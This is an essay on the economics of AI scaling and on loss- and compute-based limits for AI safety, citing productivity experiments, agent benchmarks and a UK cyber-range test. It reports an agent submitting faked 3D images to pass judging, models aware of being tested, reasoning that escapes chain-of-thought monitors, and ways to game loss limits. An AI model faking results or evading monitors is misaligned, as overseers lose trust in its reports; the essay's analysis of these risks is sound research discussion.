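Developers can keep buying compute only as long as someone expects the results to be worth the cost. Sam Altman's third observation in *Three Observations* is that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature," so each further point of intelligence would be worth far more than the last. Toby Ord makes a weaker claim in his essay for Forethought, suggesting that financial returns could outpace technical quality. If returns rose more than proportionally with spending, each extra dollar would earn more than the one before, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Neither Altman nor Ord offers a measurement.

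### The exponent that decides the returns

Suppose intelligence, I, rises with the logarithm of compute, C, as in Altman's first observation, and value, V, rises exponentially with intelligence:

I = b·ln C

V = e^(kI) = C^(kb)

Here b is the intelligence gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, and k sets how fast value rises with intelligence. Their product, kb, is the percentage rise in value when compute rises by 1%, and it doesn't depend on the units used to measure intelligence.

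| kb | Value after a tenfold rise in compute | Value per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times | 0.14 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |

Each extra unit of compute adds more value than the last if kb is above 1, and less if kb is below 1. If value is only linear in intelligence, each tenfold rise in compute adds the same amount of value, so the return on an extra unit shrinks in proportion to 1/C. The loss curve fits all of these cases, because k depends on what people can do with a better model and what they will pay for it.

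"Super-exponential" is a stronger claim than any row of the table. If V = e^(kI²), for example, a 1% rise in compute raises value by 2kb²·ln C percent. That percentage grows with compute, so it eventually exceeds 1%, whatever the constants are. Taken literally, Altman's claim implies increasing returns at some scale but does not specify that scale.

Altman infers from this claim that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, but a much weaker claim would support the same conclusion. A developer that maximises profit buys compute until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar. With kb at 0.5, a threefold fall in the price of effective compute makes it worth buying nine times as much, so spending triples. With kb at 0.15, the same fall justifies only 21% more spending. If better chips and software make effective compute about 4.5 times cheaper each year, a kb of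 about 0.46 is enough to justify training costs that grow 3.5-fold a year, the average since 2020. This calculation assumes that developers were already spending the profit-maximising amount, which is doubtful, but it shows that rapid growth in investment is not evidence of increasing returns.

### Experiments with professionals

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali tried to measure directly how training compute affects economic value. Merali paid 300 professional translators to complete 1,800 short tasks. Each translator worked either alone or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute, and earned a bonus if expert judges graded their work highly. For every tenfold increase in a model's compute, the translators finished 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. Slower translators gained most, with their time per task falling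 by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and making slides. Access to any of the 13 models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%.

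The effect of compute alone is much less certain. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time by about 6%, but if compute had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large in about three experiments out of ten. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but that split depends on this imprecise estimate.

A rise of 16.1% per tenfold increase in compute gives an exponent kb of 0.065 for the translators, and the 6% saving in time gives about 0.03 for the second group. Both values are far below 1, but they measure only what one person produces in an hour with a model's help. Better models may also attract more users, open up new kinds of work, or do a task without any person. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the value of an assistant than of the total value of AI, for which kb could be much higher.

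In the second experiment, users also limited the gain from better models. On analytical tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 out of 7. When Merali had experts grade the models' unedited answers, the grade rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People who worked with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. An employer who used the best model's unedited draft would have got better work without waiting for a new model.

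This finding may not carry over to other work, because the tasks were short and self-contained and the participants used a plain chat window. The models produced no statistically significant gain on tasks that required several steps with outside software, but Merali notes that these models lacked most of the tools AI agents already had by then.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 test whether AI can, without human help, produce work that a client or employer would want. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations who have 14 years of experience on average. *GDPval* found that the best models were improving roughly linearly over time and that their work was approaching the experts' in quality.

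The other benchmark gave a very different result in the same month. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index has 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

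By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, so we can also use the scores to make a rough comparison of costs. The last column shows the most that the testers let an agent spend on a project, divided by the agent's success rate.

| Model | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
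| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $790 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 | about $930 |

If they had spent their full limits, none of the three would have been clearly cheaper than a freelancer, even before paying someone to separate the good work from the bad. Agents may have spent less, and prices fall quickly. If the cost of Fable 5's work fell tenfold in a year, as Altman's second observation would imply, an accepted project would cost at most $93.

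The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% cannot be credited to better models alone, because in the July tests a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5's score of 16.1% covers only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. It would still be 14.6% if the model had failed every remaining project.

Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard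 for an employee.

Hong and her co-authors attribute part of the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects to the benchmarks themselves. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on these benchmarks.

### Thresholds and bottlenecks

A model that does 65% of a task well may save its employer nothing. Suppose a project takes a person one day, checking an AI's attempt takes a fifth of a day, and the person has to redo every failed attempt from scratch. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the human time per project is

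0.2 + (1 − p)

| Success rate | Human days per project | Projects per day of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 5 |

At a success rate of 16%, the person does slightly better without the AI. Above 20%, the AI starts to help, and the gains grow as it improves. Going from 80% to 95% adds three times as much output as going from 16% to 50%. In this range value rises faster than ability, which is the pattern Altman describes. But as long as a person checks everything, output cannot exceed five times its original level. To raise it further, better models would have to produce work that is easier to check, or so reliable that employers stop checking it.

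Checking AI work is hard to automate. When the Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model file and examining the object's shape.

Jobs have a similar threshold, since an employer can usually eliminate a position only when AI can do nearly all of its tasks. The threshold is less sharp when the remaining work can move to someone else. If AI does 90% of the work of ten clerks, the firm might give the rest to one of them and dismiss the other nine. But if each clerk has to do the last 10% at a different office, the firm can't dismiss any of them. A steady rise in AI's ability could thus have little effect on employment for years and then a large one within a few months.

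Bottlenecks outside the firm limit the gain in the same way as checking does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If a drug took three years to discover and seven to test, even an AI that made discovery instant would shorten the whole process by only 30%.

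Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of that transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags behind invention, by decades where safety is critical. They don't treat bottlenecks as permanent, and in the 2026 essay they ask how regulators could speed up drug testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

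### Acemoglu's formula and Epoch's growth model

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the best-known low estimates of AI's effect on productivity. He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain to the whole economy is, to a first approximation, the affected tasks' share of total costs multiplied by the proportional saving on those tasks.

According to Merali, Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 19.9% of tasks, that labour makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks, and that AI saves 27% of that labour cost. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.1%. Acemoglu then multiplies by the share of those tasks that firms find it profitable to automate, which brings his estimate down to roughly a tenth of Merali's 6.9%. This implies that he put the share at a little under a quarter.

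Merali's two papers keep the formula but let models improve, and assume that running them will be cheap enough to automate every exposed task.

| Estimate | Saving on exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 27% | about 23% | 0.7% |
| Merali, 2024 | 61% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Merali, 2025 | 175% | 100% | 19.9% |
| Merali, 2025, corrected | 64% | 100% | 7.2% |

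The third row mistakenly treats a 175% rise in output per hour as a 175% saving in cost, which is impossible because nobody can save more than the whole cost. Merali starts from the 81% gain in the experiment, adds five years of 8% time savings, and arrives at workers who produce 2.75 times as much per hour as they would without AI. These workers need 36% of the time for the same work, so the saving is 64%. With this number, the formula gives 7.2%, which is close to Merali's earlier result and still ten times Acemoglu's.

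Most of the remaining difference comes from the fourth number, which depends on the price of running AI. That price has fallen fast since 2024, so Acemoglu's low figure is partly out of date. But even if AI did every exposed task for free, the formula would give a gain of only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%. A much larger effect requires AI to become useful for far more than a fifth of tasks.

*GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, lets that share change. It combines models of how compute and algorithms improve AI, how AI takes over tasks, and how the economy grows. In the growth model, investment responds to returns, but firms face costs when they adjust quickly. Output can thus fund the compute that automates more tasks.

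Automation matters so much in models of this type because it lets investment add labour as well as machines. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI can do the workers' tasks, labour and machines can increase together, and output can keep growing roughly in proportion to both. Acemoglu's formula calculates the one-time gain from making a fixed set of tasks cheaper and leaves this process out.

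GATE is a tool for exploring scenarios, and its forecast depends on the parameters users choose. It predicts rapid growth only if the user assumes that some attainable amount of compute can automate a large share of tasks. That assumption is as hard to check as Altman's claim of super-exponential value, and the loss curve doesn't show whether it is true. The disagreement with Acemoglu is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will be able to do, and when.

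### Revenue, prices and productivity in 2026

AI companies' sales are growing fast. In spring 2026 OpenAI had annual revenue of about $25 billion and Anthropic about $19 billion, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Anthropic's figure had more than doubled from about $9 billion. Their combined revenue was about 6% of the $777 billion that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because data centres last for years and serve other customers too. Revenue also doesn't show profit, since a developer pays for research and training before a model earns anything.

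Revenue is also a poor measure of value when prices fall. After a tenfold fall in price, a company must sell ten times as much to keep its revenue constant. Most of the benefit goes to users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States (its value to users beyond what they pay) at $172 billion a year, about four times the two companies' revenue. National accounts largely miss such gains because they record what buyers pay.

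Falling prices also reduce what a developer can earn from a better model, because rivals soon sell the same ability for much less. The return on training compute could be increasing for society but diminishing for the company that pays for it.

Official statistics show little effect of AI on productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence at the Federal Reserve, mostly in June 2026. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute this mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The clearest effects are on investment and prices. Demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

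Other assessments from late 2026 also find little economic return from AI so far. In October, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). In November, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford convenes an expert panel every five years, published its third report. The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way," according to Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026). It found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

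The panel reached its verdict by comparing today's returns with today's spending, much of which is for data centres that have yet to open. At this stage, spending would exceed returns whether or not the investment eventually paid off. The panel also did not forecast a standstill. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues.

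### Which forecasts these data can test

Altman's third observation is still untested because it specifies no units or date. Investment has kept growing as he expected, but investors are betting on future value, so this growth cannot confirm that the value exists.

The productivity estimates are easier to compare with data. Spread evenly over ten years, Acemoglu's 0.7% is 0.07 percentage points a year, far too little to detect in national statistics. Merali's 2024 estimate is about 0.7 points a year, and the uncorrected 2025 estimate is about 1.8. A gain of 1.8 points a year should already be easy to detect, but Carollo and colleagues do not find it. This is stronger evidence against an even spread than against the ten-year total, because companies usually adopt a new technology slowly at first. Explosive growth scenarios from models like GATE remain mostly untested for a similar reason.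 They depend on AI doing a large share of all work, and in July 2026 AI failed on more than four fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Forecasts recorded in advance will make better tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports survey predictions from 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters, collected between October 2025 and February 2026.

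The evidence from 2026 best fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues, since AI's measured ability kept rising while its effect on the economy stayed small. But organisations' slowness to adapt is only one possible reason for the small effect. Agents failed at most freelance projects, such as producing an animation, even though the client does not have to reorganise anything to use the finished work, so the models themselves were also a limit. In Merali's second experiment, the users were the limit because they turned excellent drafts into average ones. If organisations are the main obstacle, productivity should rise first in firms that have rebuilt their work around AI, even when they use the same models as everyone else. Those firms should do little better than others if the models are the main obstacle, at least until success rates on whole projects are much higher.

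## From loss to risk

Some people find the loss curve reassuring about the dangers of AI. Some argue that progress is smooth, so people will see danger coming. Others argue that returns are diminishing, so the danger is limited. Both arguments depend on assumptions about how risk relates to ability, as well as how ability relates to loss.

### Smooth progress and sudden danger

People will see danger coming only if risk rises about as smoothly as loss falls. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, is evidence against such a smooth rise. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, and measures whether AI models can break into them without human help. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest range, Zero Energy, as a hardened network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise".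 Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts designed the range with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and spent five months building it.

The oldest of the three models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Of its successors, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's blog post on the test gives a median cost of $168.

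The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

The results do show a large change between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, the same reasoning puts its true rate below 22%.

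A small improvement in reliability can produce a jump like this. If a break-in takes 100 steps that must all succeed, increasing the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from 0.6% to 37%.

The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Recording how far each model gets along the attack path might give earlier warning, just as partial credit made some of the jumps on BIG-Bench look gradual. But an attacker who completes 90 of the 100 steps may steal nothing, so the harm can still arrive suddenly.

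Tests of three models from one developer on one cyber range show that a dangerous ability can appear without warning even when loss falls smoothly, though they can't show that every dangerous ability appears this way.

### Diminishing returns and spreading abilities

A plateau in AI progress would limit the danger only if models stopped improving before they gained dangerous abilities and the abilities they already had did not spread. The Zero Energy result is evidence against the first condition, at least for cyberattacks. Models can already break into a well-built network under favourable conditions, and they would keep that ability if progress stopped.

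The second condition looks doubtful because abilities get cheaper. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, as Sam Altman observed, then in a year the median attack on Zero Energy would cost about $17, and a year later less than $2. Gundlach and colleagues also forecast that cheap models will converge on expensive ones. If the leading closed models plateaued while ten points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, would catch up in about nine months at the pace Ivanov measured. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

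Training a capable model may also take less hardware than regulators have assumed, since most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations each. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in just under four months. The largest data centre has the capacity of 60 times as many H100s.

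backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such framework, Plan A, reasoned that researchers could safely publish better algorithms as long as inspectors watched every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, that reasoning fails. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Outsiders would also need Anthropic's methods, which the company keeps secret.

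The argument from diminishing returns is sounder for dangers that require abilities no model yet has, such as improving itself without human help. A plateau would also give defenders time to prepare for a known level of attack, using the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organisations to reassess their resilience. A plateau would therefore make the world safer only if defences improve faster than the ability to attack spreads.

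### Pachocki's common limits

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He therefore proposes limiting the loss itself, which developers can measure even when they cannot predict the abilities that come with it.

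Developers would agree on a limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until they had reached an agreed, concrete milestone in understanding or monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, calls loss a natural metric for limits in many schemes for pacing AI, which means slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to stop.

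Developers might reach such a limit soon. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the rate METR measured since February 2026, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

A common limit on loss also requires developers to measure loss in the same unit. Claude 1, from 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own test, so a naive limit of 0.70 would have ruled it out more than three years ago. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's tokenizer, which uses more tokens per word, would make its models look closer to any limit set per token. Boaz Barak and others replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokenizers was not hard. Measuring every developer's loss in bits per byte on the same hidden text would largely solve this problem.

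### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim. He writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure the capability that a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

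Developers could also make their loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how training adjustments shrink near the end of a run, or training partly on a goal other than next-token prediction. One crude method would be to have the model give 4% of its probability to tokens that never occur in the test text. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, turning a true loss of 0.66 into a reported 0.70. The developer could remove the distortion before using the model.

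An auditor would probably catch that trick, but subtler ones could pass as ordinary engineering choices. They would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a score such as the ECI is harder, since the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it. Davidmanheim partly disagrees, because he thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game than pretraining loss, though he accepts that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

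Kaplan's third concern is that a cap on pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a badly designed task can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what its users want. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

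Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four models post-trained at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that departs from what people intend.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

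The stronger base models did better, but this is weak evidence for Kaplan's concern. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, as he acknowledges, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the base model, while his claim is about the amount of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the debate over how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits, and offers a mathematical framework for measuring these changes.

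Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors nothing to read. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with the models they watch. On balance, he considers it riskier to cap pretraining without limiting reinforcement learning.

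The case for a loss limit is strongest here, because loss may be a good proxy for how much a model can do without leaving a readable trace, even though it is a poor proxy for overall ability. The danger that a model could do a lot without such a trace is closely related to Pachocki's example of a milestone, a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors.

### How much a cap would slow progress

In a study posted on 30 November 2026, Ivanov found that open-weight models improved 52% as fast at a fixed loss as at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). This gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. If the same ratio held for the leading developers, he concludes, a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection to a cap, because halving the speed is better than doing nothing and may even be the right amount of slowdown.

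He is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models, especially under a cap that left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Progress at a fixed loss could speed up as developers moved staff and chips into those methods, or it might slow down as the easiest gains on any given base model ran out. Open-weight developers have also trained on the outputs of closed models whose base models kept improving, and a cap on the leading companies would weaken that source of progress.

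Even at the measured rate, ability at a fixed loss would rise by 6.9 ECI points a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that gain is equivalent to an almost threefold increase in compute.

Developers would also keep finding better algorithms during a cap, an objection Zach Stein-Perlman raises in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Lorica makes a similar point. If a cap lasted two years while software efficiency tripled annually, the first run after the cap would have nine times the effective compute of the last run before it, even on the same chips. Under the Chinchilla exponent, its reducible loss would be 29% lower, so the pause would have delayed the danger but made it arrive more abruptly.

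### Alternatives to a cap on loss

Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning, but developers would also track the ability of finished models, for example with the ECI, and test how well models can evade monitoring. They would measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to employees', and test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting such evaluators.

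These measures could support a cooling-off period, an idea proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After it finished training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it for research on stronger AI. This targets the feedback loop directly, whereas a cap on loss targets it indirectly, by restricting the models that drive it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research on new capabilities. In its illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. This would slow research on algorithms as well as training runs, which answers Stein-Perlman's objection. But someone would have to classify every large computing job, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel them. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could keep the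 error to about 6% despite that incentive.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already use training compute as a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26.

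Such rules largely assume that AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs. Caputo (2025) observed this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when developers were turning to reasoning models. Models below a fixed threshold also become more capable as algorithms improve. If software efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^25 in 2024. If efficiency instead grows tenfold every year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the 2024 figure is 10^27.

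According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic says it trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than that on a single run. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the scope of regulation, according to the same article. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

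According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. He puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, would answer much of this objection.

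The measures have different blind spots.

| Measure | Reflects better pretraining methods | Reflects reinforcement learning | When the developer knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Only the compute used | Before training |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | After pretraining |
| Capability index | Yes | Yes | After all training |

Loss is a better measure than compute of what pretraining has achieved, but compute can be good enough for a threshold because crossing one usually leads to more testing and reporting. If the alarm is false, the developer loses some time and money. A cap on loss would halt a line of development, and wrongly assuming that models within the cap are safe could be even worse.

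### Evidence for a single-number limit

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives three requirements for rules that restrict research compute, and these requirements apply equally well to a limit on loss. Restricting the measured quantity should slow progress substantially, even when companies try to get around the rule, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger must also correspond to a similar level of that danger across companies and years.

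Evaluators could check this by running many models from several developers through tests like Zero Energy and recording how far each model got. The results would support the limit if loss predicted them for developers whose models weren't used to fit the formula, and did so more accurately than compute or the ECI.

The same data would show how quickly the limit goes out of date. In Ivanov's formula, ECI = a − b·L + c·t, ability at a fixed loss L rises by c points a year. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to raise the minimum permitted loss by c/b nats a year, so each year's base models would have to predict less accurately than the previous year's. If dangerous abilities followed the same pattern, a fixed limit would give less protection every year.

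A company could test how easily developers could game the limit by asking one team to raise a model's measured loss by 0.05 without weakening the finished model, and asking outside auditors to detect the manipulation. If the auditors usually failed, the limit would work only for companies that already wanted to obey it.

A controlled experiment is needed to test Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning. A developer could take a small and a large base model, train the small one with much more reinforcement learning until both reached the same ECI score, and compare how often each misbehaved. Neither model could be allowed to recognise the tests as tests. If the small model behaved worse, a cap on loss alone would make AI of a given ability more dangerous.
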